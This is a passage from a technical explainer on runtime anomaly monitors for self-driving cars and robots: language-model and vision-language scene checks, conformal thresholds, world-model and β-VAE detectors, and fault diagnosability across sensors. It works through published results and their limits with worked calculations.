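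Neither kind of monitor is well suited to detecting the truck carrying traffic lights, because its parts are familiar and the perception network labels them correctly. To detect the car's mistake, software has to consider what the objects mean together. Researchers have tried using language models for this.

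## Detecting scenes whose meaning is unusual

A *language model* is a neural network trained on a very large amount of writing to predict text. It can often produce judgements that people find obvious, such as that traffic lights on the back of a truck don't control traffic. Elhafsi and colleagues used one to monitor their simulated car, which stopped for such lights. The language model was given a description of each scene, rather than the camera image, and labelled the scene normal or anomalous.

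### Four questions about every object

The monitor checked the scene twice a second. OWL-ViT, an object detector that finds things in an image from a list written by engineers, looked for objects paired with phrases such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". Software put the list of detected objects into a *prompt*, the text a language model responds to, and sent the prompt to text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model.

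The prompt led the model through four questions about each object: whether it is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the car's behaviour, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause unsafe or unpredictable manoeuvres. In a worked example, a cyclist and a car were normal, but a bright green balloon carried by a pedestrian was an anomaly because the autonomous car might mistake it for a green light.

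Elhafsi and colleagues compared this monitor with two general detectors. One uses the Mahalanobis distance between image features. The other, SCOD, estimates how uncertain an object detector is about its output. The table shows the share of anomalies each caught and how often it raised an alarm when no anomaly was in view.

| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards | Traffic lights on trucks | Strange objects | False alarms |
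|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| Language model with corrected descriptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |

The strange objects, such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane, are closer to ordinary novelty than to a misleading combination. Both general detectors caught fewer of the billboards than of the trucks. This may be because the car's object detector often failed to recognise the simulated truck, so the truck scenes also contained ordinary perception errors.

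The scoring flatters all the monitors. An anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while it was in view, but false alarms counted separately at each check. If an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, a monitor that raises alarms at random in 22 per cent of checks has ten chances to hit it and succeeds with probability

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92,

which happens to equal the language model's overall detection rate. Luck can't explain the whole result, because the Mahalanobis detector had nearly the same false-alarm rate and caught only 48 per cent under the same rule. With corrected descriptions, random alarms at the 8 per cent rate would catch about 57 per cent, and the language model caught everything. Still, 22 per cent of checks is a false alarm every two or three seconds, and at ordinary traffic lights the rate was 46 per cent.

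### Wrong descriptions and wrong reasoning

Most of the errors came from the scene description. OWL-ViT sometimes labeled a real stop sign as a picture of one on a billboard when there was no billboard, possibly because the simulator's lighting made the background look flat. The language model then reasoned correctly from the false description. This error could be dangerous, because a car whose fallback is to disregard pictures of signs would drive through a real stop sign.

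The language model also made its own mistakes. It flagged a building by the road because the building might block the view, and it once accepted a stop sign on a billboard because a car should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. In both cases, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the answer. Vague wording caused further errors, as when the model interpreted "a house on the sidewalk" as a house blocking the pavement. The answers also tended to copy the reasoning in the worked example. Without examples, the model listed more possible problems, but fewer of them mattered for driving.

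This monitor outputs only a verdict, so engineers have no threshold to adjust. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* adds a confidence score to a similar procedure, but the score is useful only if answers with higher confidence are wrong less often.

A second experiment shows that an unusual scene is not the same as a failure. A simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. Some of these objects, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks, resembled a block or bowl. The language model flagged 86 per cent of the scenes with a lookalike and 16 per cent of those with an unrelated object. An autoencoder flagged 51 and 24 per cent respectively.

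The language model's alarms agreed well with human judgement but did not predict whether the robot would fail. Among the 250 scenes with a lookalike, the robot failed in 113 of the 216 that the model flagged (52 per cent) and in 23 of the 34 it did not flag (68 per cent). The arm's learned controller often failed for no visible reason, such as by reaching for an empty part of the table, and a monitor that checks for confusing objects can't predict such errors. The controller failed about 30 per cent of the time even without an extra object.

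### A fast alarm and a slower decision

A language model takes seconds to write out its reasoning, so the system in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses this step only after a faster check has raised an alarm.

The fast check uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model calculates from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Before the system goes into service, engineers store the embeddings of many normal scene descriptions. For each new description with embedding *e*, the software finds the most similar stored embedding *e*(*i*) and calculates the score

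*s* = −max (*e* · *e*(*i*)) / (|*e*| |*e*(*i*)|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists and equals 1 when they point the same way. To set the threshold, the software scores each normal description against all the others and picks the value that 95 per cent of the scores stay below. Suppose 95 per cent of normal scenes have a match with a similarity of at least 0.90, but the closest match to a truck carrying traffic lights reaches only 0.81. The truck's score of −0.81 is above the threshold of −0.90, so the software raises an alarm. Most experiments averaged over the five closest matches, so the score depended less on any single stored scene.

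The alarm shows only that the store contains nothing similar to the current scene. A slower language model then determines whether the anomaly matters and, if so, which fallback to use. One test used invented scenes from an air taxi's flights, in which a passenger plane on a known route was harmless but a fighter jet was dangerous. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89 per cent of the dangerous cases and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, it called for a fallback in only 65 per cent of the dangerous cases.

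The table gives the average times that Sinha and colleagues measured with a small onboard computer, which sent the slow queries to a remote server. The last column shows how far a car would travel in that time at 20 metres per second.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Find objects and embed the description with a small model, MPNet | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Find objects and embed the description with a larger model, Mistral | 0.35 s | 7 m |
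| Choose a response with GPT-3.5 | 3.1 s | 62 m |
| Choose a response with GPT-4, step by step | 18.9 s | 378 m |

#### Keeping the fallbacks open

A fallback may become impossible while the slower model is still running. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second gets an alarm 100 metres before the end of a lay-by, and the model takes 4.3 seconds to respond. If the car holds its speed, it covers 86 metres and can't stop in the remaining 14, because braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 50 metres. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared while it waits, it covers about 68 metres and is then moving at 11.4 metres per second, so it can stop in another 16 metres. It can still carry on if the model classifies the anomaly as harmless.

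The planner enforces this by calculating one path to the goal and one to each fallback at every step. The fallback paths must be identical for the first *K* seconds, where *K* is the longest time the slower model should need. After an alarm, the vehicle follows this shared part. In 500 simulated flights, a small drone always reached the fallback the model had chosen. An earlier planner that kept fallback paths ready but ignored the delay succeeded 23 per cent of the time, and one that looked for a path only after the decision succeeded 15 per cent of the time.

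Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle will reach the chosen fallback if the planner starts with a feasible plan, its model of the vehicle's motion is correct and the answer arrives within *K* seconds. Neither the proof nor the 100 per cent result shows whether the chosen fallback is a good one. For a real drone, they set *K* to 4.3 seconds because 95 per cent of 500 test queries were answered within that time. The other 5 per cent would have fallen outside the guarantee, although no reply came late during the flights. A system in service would need a default for late replies, such as landing at the nearest safe site.

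The real drone's task was to land on a red box. When another drone occupied that box, the language model chose a blue box, and when both were occupied, it chose to hover in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the alarm, but the drone only slowed down until the model classified the keyboard as harmless.

#### How good the fast alarm is

On the simulated driving scenes from the earlier study, the Mistral embeddings caught 95 per cent of the anomalies with 5 per cent false alarms. But these figures depend on correct object descriptions. With OWL-ViT's raw output, accuracy was 70 per cent at best, so errors in the descriptions again limited detection.

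Embedding the image directly with CLIP removes the need for a description. This method caught 86 per cent of anomalies, also with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. On routes that were missing from the stored scenes, however, CLIP's false-alarm rate rose to 57 per cent, against 19 per cent for Mistral. CLIP's embedding changes with the appearance of each new street, while a text that lists a car, a stop sign and a house changes much less.

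### Models that look at the picture

A *vision-language model* accepts images as well as text, so it does not need a separate text description of the scene, which could leave out details. Asking one directly whether a scene is anomalous works only moderately well. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate at 85 per cent, but it missed 30 per cent of the anomalies and took 25 seconds per image.

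The paper's own method, SAVANT, first asks the model to describe four aspects of the image: the street, the infrastructure (such as signs and signals), the movable objects, and the environment (including weather and lighting). A fifth query then gives the model the image and all four descriptions and asks whether anything is inconsistent. This makes the model less likely to overlook the billboard on which a stop sign is pictured while it attends to the traffic.

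The images came from CODA, a collection of unusual real driving scenes. Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted labels for all 9,640 images, and two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of them. Brusnicki and colleagues set aside 1,020 of the reviewed images for testing, half of them anomalous. They used the rest to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model that can run locally, to answer in one step.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Anomalies caught | Time per image | Queries |
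|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, single question | 73% | 62% | 2.6 s | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SAVANT with tuned prompts | 88% | 90% | 17.8 s | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 55% | 48% | 1.7 s | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training | 94% | 91% | 0.08 s | 1 |

Checking one image per second with the five-query version would take 18,000 queries per hour of driving, and each answer would come about 18 seconds late. The small model avoids both problems because it outputs only two *tokens* (the word fragments that language models produce one at a time), while the full procedure outputs nearly 800.

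The 94 per cent score probably overstates how well the small model would perform on the road. Gemini drafted the labels for both the training and the test images, so the score partly measures how well the small model reproduces Gemini's labels, as corrected by the reviewers. All the images also came from one collection. The figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent, which at one image a second is more than 100 false alarms an hour. If one image in 1,000 were anomalous, only about one alarm in 36 would be real.

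Speeding up a model can also make it miss anomalies. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a monitor that runs alongside the driving software, checks the scene once or twice a second, and hands control to a fallback system when it finds an anomaly. They cut the time per check from 25 seconds to about half a second by using faster calculations and storing each of the model's parameters in 4 bits. But with another 4-bit format, NF4, the model caught just 10.6 per cent of the anomalies in video, although it remained competitive on still images. Engineers therefore have to test the compressed model on the kind of input it will receive in the car.

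### Judging the car's action

The truck carrying traffic lights is harmless if the car drives on, so a monitor that flags every such scene will raise alarms even when the car is driving correctly. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the car's action suits the scene. A vision-language model watches a short video that stops 2.5 seconds before the clip ends and predicts whether a good driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares the prediction with what the car did.

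On 235 computer-generated clips, this method was right 83 per cent of the time. It detected 77 per cent of the wrong actions, compared with 54 per cent when the same model judged the whole video in one step, but its false alarm rate was 12 per cent rather than 7. A variant with hand-marked decision times detected 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a printed stop sign. It detected only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard in an unusual form, such as a fire hose across the road, though these errors are usually more dangerous.

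These results aren't comparable with SAVANT's because the task and images differ. They are also more preliminary. Adejumo and colleagues chose part of the prompt from over 30 wordings using the same clips. The variant took a median of 47 seconds per clip, and the method evaluates an action the car has already taken. To prevent a mistake, it would have to check the planned path instead, and do so much faster.

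In one of their side experiments, a model given extra training scored 94 per cent on new versions of scenes it had trained on, but only about 74 per cent when whole families of scenes were new. This matters for every trained monitor, because a real anomaly is more likely to resemble a scene from a new family.

### What each kind of monitor is blind to

A comparison of two cameras removes exactly the information that a semantic monitor needs. Write the two measurements as

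*y*₁ = *s* + *e*₁ and *y*₂ = *s* + *e*₂,

where *s* is what a perfect camera would record and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the cameras' errors. The difference is *e*₁ − *e*₂. The scene *s* cancels out, whatever it contains, so the residual is equally small for a working traffic light and for one on a truck. A prediction over time has the same limit, because the truck moves like any other.

Comparing scene descriptions can fail to reveal a sensor fault. If a camera freezes on a picture of an empty road, the description stays "a road, a building by the road", and its embedding stays just as close to the stored normal scenes. A vision-language model that receives several frames might detect that nothing moves, but a stationary car's camera also produces identical views, so the software would need the car's speed to distinguish a frozen camera from a stationary car.

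A small calibration error is no easier to find. If a camera turns by 1 degree on its mount, an object 50 metres away appears

50 × tan 1° ≈ 0.9 metres

to one side, which may be enough to put a cyclist in the wrong lane. The description will usually still be "a cyclist on the road". The text embeddings coped better than CLIP with new streets because they leave out visual detail, and for the same reason they would tend to miss a slight blur or shift.

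Elhafsi and colleagues came closest to testing one method on both kinds of problem. On ordinary scenes, they checked whether each monitor raised an alarm when the car's own object detector got a box or label wrong. SCOD caught 80 per cent of these errors, the Mahalanobis detector 39 per cent and the language model 9 per cent. All three also raised false alarms on roughly half of the correct outputs, so even SCOD is far from usable. The language model did worse than random alarms, probably in part because it was given OWL-ViT's description rather than the output of the detector it was supposed to check.

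These errors came from misinterpreting undamaged images, not from sensor faults. Neither this study nor those by Sinha, Brusnicki and Adejumo and their colleagues tested a monitor on both misleading scenes and data from a frozen or misaligned camera. SAVANT partly mixes the two hazards, because its environment category includes fog and poor lighting as well as unusual conditions. Brusnicki and colleagues found environmental anomalies the hardest to detect, particularly when nothing else in the scene was unusual. The small model also gives the same one-word verdict for fog as for a stop sign on a billboard, although the car should slow down for fog and drive past the billboard.

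## Detectors for named conditions combined with a general detector

Some researchers combine targeted detectors with a general one so that alarms also indicate the right response. The system identifies the conditions it has detectors for and reports any other anomaly as unfamiliar.

Two examples are a robot that reads gauges in industrial plants and a simulated car that can attribute an alarm to rain or brightness. Both use *conformal prediction*, which compares new scores with scores from known data.

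### A threshold from 20 scores

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how to use the procedure to detect anomalies. An engineer starts with any detector that gives unusual inputs higher scores. The engineer then scores *n* normal inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α. Counting from the smallest score, the threshold is the one with rank

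⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose that 20 normal videos get these scores:

0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0, 4.7, 6.2.

For a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 19th score, 4.7, because 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19.

If a new normal video is of the same kind as the other 20, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 21. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5 per cent. Unlike the chi-square test in a lander's Kalman filter, this calculation doesn't require errors to follow a Gaussian distribution.

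A small calibration set limits how low a rate the engineer can guarantee. With 20 scores, the lowest is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, which requires setting the threshold at the largest score. Guaranteeing 1 per cent takes at least 99 scores.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guaranteed rate is an average over all possible calibration sets, so the true false-alarm rate for any one set can be higher. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for this variation. It implies that about 39 per cent of calibration sets with 20 scores lead to a true rate above the intended 10 per cent, and about 7 per cent lead to one above 20 per cent. With 1,000 scores, the true rate is typically between 8 and 12 per cent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) offers guarantees for the engineer's particular calibration set, but reports that these sometimes reduce the power to detect outliers.

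The guarantee also requires the calibration data and normal operating data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. Summer and winter videos usually are not exchangeable. If winter light raised every normal score in the example by 2, the threshold of 4.7 would reject seven of the same 20 videos, a false-alarm rate of 35 per cent. Consecutive pictures from one drive are not exchangeable either, because each resembles the one before.

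Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't cover how many anomalies a detector catches, which depends on the score. The guarantee is calculated only from the scores of normal videos, so a detector that gave every video a random score would still satisfy it, and would catch about 9.5 per cent of anomalies by chance.

### A robot that reads gauges

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built a monitor for Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with a camera that can turn and zoom. The monitor sorts each gauge inspection into one of three classes. In a success, the camera centres the gauge and the robot can read it accurately. In a known failure, the gauge is out of view, partly hidden or at too wide an angle, and the robot may report a wrong value. In an anomaly, glare, shadow or blur prevents any reading.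 Ho and colleagues consider known failures more dangerous than anomalies because a wrong value could hide a fault in the plant's equipment.

The monitor uses a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot will see next. Nvidia's Cosmos Tokenizer first compresses each video frame into a grid of numbers. A second network predicts the next frame's grid from the current one, and the score is the difference between the predicted and actual grids. This score is a residual, like the lander's, but the prediction comes from a learned model instead of the laws of motion.

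Ho and colleagues trained one world model on videos of successes and another on videos of known failures. Each model should have low prediction error on the kind of video it was trained on and high error on other kinds. A video's score for each model is that model's largest prediction error on the video, and each model has its own threshold.

| Success model's error | Failure model's error | Label |
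|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | Above threshold | Success |
| Above threshold | Below threshold | Known failure |
| Above threshold | Above threshold | Anomaly |
| Below threshold | Below threshold | None |

The last row is a gap in the rule, which assigns a label only once at least one error has crossed its threshold.

#### Accuracy

The study used videos averaging about ten seconds, from an office and an industrial site. Each model had 14 videos for training and six for validation. Ho and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on 45 successes and 37 known failures, then tested the monitor on another 45 successes and 37 known failures, plus 53 anomalies. These add up to 257 videos, although the reported total is 290. They collected all the data within one month, and they don't claim the conformal guarantee because they can't be sure that later data will be exchangeable with these.

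The table shows how many test videos got the right label with two settings of the thresholds. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| True class | Thresholds at the 90% level | Thresholds at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 41 of 45 (91%) | 34 of 45 (76%) |
| Known failure | 34 of 37 (92%) | 33 of 37 (89%) |
| Anomaly | 48 of 53 (91%) | 41 of 53 (77%) |

Raising the thresholds made the monitor recognise fewer successes, although a higher threshold normally makes a detector accept more normal data. To be recognised, a success must fall below the success model's threshold and exceed the failure model's threshold. With higher thresholds, more successes fell below both.

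The test included only 53 anomalies, so if they were independent, the true detection rate at the lower setting could be anywhere from about 80 to 96 per cent. Ho and colleagues also report a single accuracy for all known failures, so it isn't clear whether the monitor recognises a hidden needle as reliably as a missing gauge.

At the lower setting, scoring by pixel reconstruction error identified only 49 per cent of anomalies, while scoring by Mahalanobis distance identified all of them. Ho and colleagues suspect that the Mahalanobis score overfitted the calibration videos, and its timing supports this. It recognised successes an average of nine seconds before a human observer did, in videos that last about ten seconds. That early in a video, it was probably responding to something in the recording other than how well the camera could see the gauge.

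#### Delay

Using the world model's prediction error, the monitor responded on average 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before the human observer. However, acting on the first alarm could lead a robot to accept a blurred gauge. In anomalous videos, the failure model's error crossed its threshold about 0.7 seconds before the success model's, on average, and the rule labels the video "success" until the second crossing. Waiting for the whole video avoids this mistake but loses the time gained over the human observer.

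In an office trial with the real robot, the camera took two frames of each gauge. After a success, the robot waited for a command to move on. After a known failure, it noted the gauge and planned to return once it had visited the others. If a distant gauge was blurry, it zoomed in and tried again. Each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the models ran on a remote computer. Ho and colleagues expect that the models, which need about 1.5 gigabytes of storage, could run on the robot itself. They give no accuracy figures for this trial.

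### Separating rain from brightness in one network

The gauge monitor needs one world model for successes and another for failures. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) tried to use a single network to detect unfamiliar images and identify the cause.

They used a *β-variational autoencoder*, or β-VAE, whose encoder describes a picture with a set of *latent units*, each with a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus β times a penalty, which for each unit is

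*D* = (*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²) / 2.

The penalty is zero when *μ* is 0 and *σ* is 1 for every picture, and the unit then carries no information. A unit with *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3. Raising β above 1 strengthens the penalty, which tends to concentrate information in a few units. If rain and brightness vary independently, they may end up in different units, but training doesn't ensure this. If β is too high, the units carry too little information to be useful.

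The best settings found in a search were 30 units and a β of 1.4. The separation was still slight, with a score of 0.0018, where 1 would be complete separation.

#### Assigning units to detectors

To find the units that responded to each condition, Ramakrishna and colleagues then measured how much *D* changed between successive pictures in three simulated scenes that differed in rain and three that differed in brightness. This change varied most in unit 2 across the rain scenes and in unit 25 across the brightness scenes, so these units became the targeted detectors for rain and brightness. Five units, including these two, served together as the general detector. Unit 25 was also the second most sensitive to rain, so the two targeted detectors were not fully independent.

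When the car drives, *D* serves as the anomaly score. The software calculates a *p-value*, the share of 2,000 calibration pictures that score at least as high as the new one. A single low value could be chance, so the software combines the last 20:

*M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ *ε* *p*(*i*)^(*ε* − 1) d*ε*.

*M* is about 0.12 if all 20 p-values are 0.5, and about 2,900 if all are 0.1. A cumulative-sum test on the logarithm of *M* then raises the alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos had developed this procedure in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), using reconstruction error as the score.

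#### Accuracy, time and memory

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the detector on a slow car in the CARLA simulator. After an alarm, the car switched from its neural network to the simulator's autopilot, which had perfect knowledge of the road, so a real car could not use the same fallback.

The detector's *F1 score*, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 97 per cent. In another version of the network, with β at 1, using only five of the 30 units raised the F1 score from 86 to 96 per cent and cut the time per picture from 379 to 75 milliseconds. But the lower of its two sensitivities, to rain and to brightness, fell from 73 to 63 per cent. The study's printed formulas for precision and recall are swapped, which doesn't affect the F1 score but makes the sensitivity figures less certain.

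The table compares the main detector with two alternatives that use a separate network for each condition. One, Deep-SVDD, learns to map normal pictures close to a single point and flags pictures that land far from it. The other flags pictures that an ordinary variational autoencoder reconstructs badly.

| Method | Time per picture | Delay before an alarm | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, general detector | 74 ms | 12.6 pictures | 2.5 GB |
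| Two Deep-SVDD networks | 43 ms | 11.2 pictures | 6.4 GB |
| Two reconstruction networks | 57 ms | 12.9 pictures | 7.2 GB |

The two targeted detectors add only 0.23 gigabytes, so the β-VAE saved more than half the memory. But the β-VAE was slower and used almost all of the 77 milliseconds between pictures. Its delay was 12.6 pictures, or about one second. The test car moved half a metre in that time, but a car at 20 metres per second would travel 19 metres.

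The memory advantage of a β-VAE over separate reconstruction networks should grow with the number of conditions. Ramakrishna and colleagues project that 38 conditions would require 137 gigabytes with separate networks and 11 gigabytes with a β-VAE. They did not build either system, and a network that barely separated two conditions seems unlikely to separate 38.

#### A road that was neither wet nor bright

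The most revealing test used a new road with familiar rain and brightness. The β-VAE's general detector raised an alarm but neither targeted detector did, so the system could infer that something other than rain or brightness had changed. The separate networks also raised alarms, but attributed the change to rain or brightness. Ramakrishna and colleagues report a precision of 46 per cent for the β-VAE on this scene and roughly 1 per cent for the alternatives. A precision of 46 per cent is still too low for a car to choose its fallback from the label alone.

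A small trial with real street pictures from the nuImages collection was less conclusive. The detector flagged 65 of 70 pictures in which either pedestrians or traffic were missing. It missed the first five, or 2.5 seconds at two pictures a second, because it had not yet accumulated enough evidence. The comparison scene without an anomaly had only 30 pictures, too few to estimate a useful false-alarm rate.

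### Fixing the units before training

Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), two of whom were on the β-VAE team, found a weakness in assigning units after training. In *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder*, they retrained the older method on new simulated scenes. Its AUROC was 0.70 for unfamiliar rain but only 0.25, worse than guessing, for an unfamiliar city. The procedure had selected the same unit, number 125, for both conditions.

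Rahiminasab and colleagues' new version reserves unit 3 for rain and unit 6 for the city before training starts. Training compares groups of pictures that differ in only one condition. If only the rain differs, it penalises the network when unit 3 stays the same or any other unit changes. This raised the AUROC to 0.98 for rain and 0.89 for the city, though the researchers measured the improvement themselves. The method still needs pictures sorted by every condition it should name.

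The general detector in such systems has changed more than the detectors for named conditions. *Demo Abstract* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) showed that a detector could stop a small robot in a miniature town while sharing the onboard computer with object detection and lane following. But Keser and colleagues, who use foundation models, cite comparisons in which other methods detected changes in weather and light better than variational autoencoders.

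In robotics, researchers have moved towards predicting what should happen next. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sets conformal thresholds using only successful runs. It reports an average best accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation, counting successes and failures equally. The gauge monitor adapts its world model from *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which also learns only from normal runs. *Foresight* (2026) uses a world model that takes the robot's planned actions into account, so it can check whether what happens matches the plan. Ho and colleagues couldn't use action-based scores because a person controlled their robot remotely.

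### When an unknown anomaly gets a known label

Mislabelling an anomaly can be worse than leaving it unlabelled. Rahiminasab and colleagues describe a car trained in dry cities. They suggest that it should switch to a more cautious driving model in rain, because handing control to an inattentive driver may be more dangerous. It should hand over to the driver on a rural road whose hazards nobody has analysed. If the system mistakes the rural road for rain, the car slows down a little and keeps driving itself instead of handing over.

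Ordinary classifiers are prone to mistaking unknown inputs for known ones, as when one labels a dog a truck. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, note that a classifier limited to known classes enlarges the region each known fault occupies, so unknown faults may fall inside it. Representing each fault by a single average can add to the problem. Suppose a known fault produces a feature value near 2 in one operating mode of a chemical plant and near 8 in another. The average is 5, so an unknown fault with a value of 5 matches it exactly. Their method gives each cluster its own centre, so the unknown fault is 3 units from the nearest one.

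A fault that combines two known ones is another difficult case. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) trains a system on normal bearings and on bearings with damage to the inner or outer ring, then tests it on bearings with both kinds of damage. The system rejects a known label if the distance to the nearest class is more than three standard deviations, or more than 0.3 times the distance to the second nearest. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a sample at distances of 1.4 and 2 from the two nearest classes passes the first test, because 1.4 is less than 1.5, but fails the second, because 1.4/2 = 0.7, which is more than 0.3. The system reports an unknown fault instead of choosing one ring.

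Conformal prediction can also express this kind of doubt. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that sets a separate threshold for each class and keeps every label whose score is low enough. For a camera image, it might keep both "rain" and "glare", and the car can then choose a response that suits both, such as slowing down. If it keeps no label, this suggests an unfamiliar cause. With α at 10 per cent, the method keeps the true label of a known condition at least 90 per cent of the time, but it does not guarantee that it will reject every label when the condition is unknown.

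In the gauge study, two of the 53 anomalies were labelled known failures at the lower setting, and three resembled both classes. At the higher setting, five were labelled known failures and seven resembled both. Mislabelling an anomaly as a known failure does little harm, because the robot only leaves a gauge in glare and returns later, when the light may have improved. Labelling a half-hidden needle a success is worse, because the operator may then trust a wrong reading.

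A simple calculation shows how reliable a label has to be. Suppose that the specific fallback costs 1 if the label is right and 50 if it is wrong, while a cautious general fallback always costs 5. If the label is right with probability *q*, the specific fallback is better only when

*q* + 50(1 − *q*) < 5,

which means *q* > 0.92. In the gauge test, the label "known failure" was right for 34 of at least 36 videos, or at most 94 per cent. If all four misjudged successes also got that label, the figure was 85 per cent. With these invented costs, the robot might do better to use the general fallback.

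The result of a specific fallback can sometimes show whether the detector named the right condition. If the robot zooms in on a blurry gauge and the picture stays blurry, distance was probably not the cause, and the robot can try something else. But if a car slows down because it has mistaken a rural road for rain, slowing down does not reveal the mistake.

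## Locating the faulty component in a simulated self-driving car

Engineers need examples of each condition to label an alarm as rain or as a badly framed gauge. In a car with several sensors, they can also locate a faulty component by comparing the components and noting which comparisons fail. If there are three angle-of-attack vanes on an aircraft, the one that disagrees with the other two is probably wrong. A driverless car is harder to diagnose because its cameras, lidar, radar and software can each be wrong in several ways.

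Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, developed a method for interpreting these comparisons and tested it on a simulated car. They count a wrong output as a fault even if the part that produced it works as built, such as when a neural network fails to recognise an overturned truck in a clear picture.

### Comparing lists of obstacles

The monitored software had four *modules*, programs that each do one job. Three detected obstacles, one from camera images, one from lidar and one from radar. The fourth, sensor fusion, merged the three lists of obstacles into one.

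Each list can miss an obstacle or include one that doesn't exist, place an obstacle more than 2.5 metres from its true position, or give it the wrong type, such as "car" for a cyclist. Antonante and colleagues wrote a test for each of these three kinds of error. The first counts the obstacles in two lists and fails if the numbers differ. The second pairs each obstacle with the nearest one in the other list and fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart. The third fails if two paired obstacles have different types. All three tests cover only the area both sensors can see.

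Four lists form six pairs, so there are 18 tests. These tests use only the modules' outputs, but engineers can add other kinds. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) includes checks that a measurement lies in a plausible range and that it agrees with the previous one. An alarm from a general detector of unfamiliar images can serve as another test.

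### Four faults and three tests

Suppose a pedestrian is standing ahead, in view of the camera, lidar and radar, and the car runs only three tests. This invented table shows which tests fail for each of four faults.

| Fault | Camera and lidar count the same obstacles | Camera and lidar agree on position | Lidar and radar agree on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses the pedestrian | Fails | Passes | Passes |
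| Lidar misses the pedestrian | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Lidar places the pedestrian 4 metres too far away | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Radar misses the pedestrian | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The position tests pass when a sensor misses the pedestrian, because there is then no pair of positions to compare.

A fault is *detectable* if it makes at least one test fail. The radar's fault is not detectable here, because no test in its row fails. The car can tell two faults apart if their rows differ. The misplaced pedestrian has a row of its own, so the car can isolate that fault to the lidar. But the first two rows are identical, so if the camera or the lidar misses the pedestrian, the car can tell that one of them is wrong but not which one to ignore.

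Adding a test that compares the number of obstacles from the camera and the radar makes it possible to tell all four faults apart. The test fails if either sensor misses the pedestrian, and passes for both lidar faults. The radar's fault becomes detectable, and the camera's fault now differs from the lidar's because it makes two counting tests fail instead of one. A test comparing the type of obstacle from the camera and lidar would add nothing, because it passes in all four rows.

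### How many faults the tests can identify at once

The table assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. If the lidar and the radar both miss the pedestrian, both counting tests fail, just as they do when only the camera misses it. The four tests can therefore identify any single fault in the table, but not every pair of faults.

Antonante and colleagues call a system *κ-diagnosable* if the test results always identify every fault when at most κ faults are present. This requires that no two different sets of up to κ faults can produce the same results. The example with four tests is 1-diagnosable.

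The concept comes from 1960s research on computers whose processors test one another. Suppose each test compares two outputs, always fails if exactly one is wrong, and may pass if both are wrong in the same way. With *N* possible faults, κ can then be at most (*N* − 1)/2. It also can't exceed the number of tests covering the least-tested fault. For three sensors that can each fail in one way, κ is at most 1, which is why two frozen vanes could outvote a working one.

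For the simulated car's 18 tests, the limit depends on how reliable the tests are.

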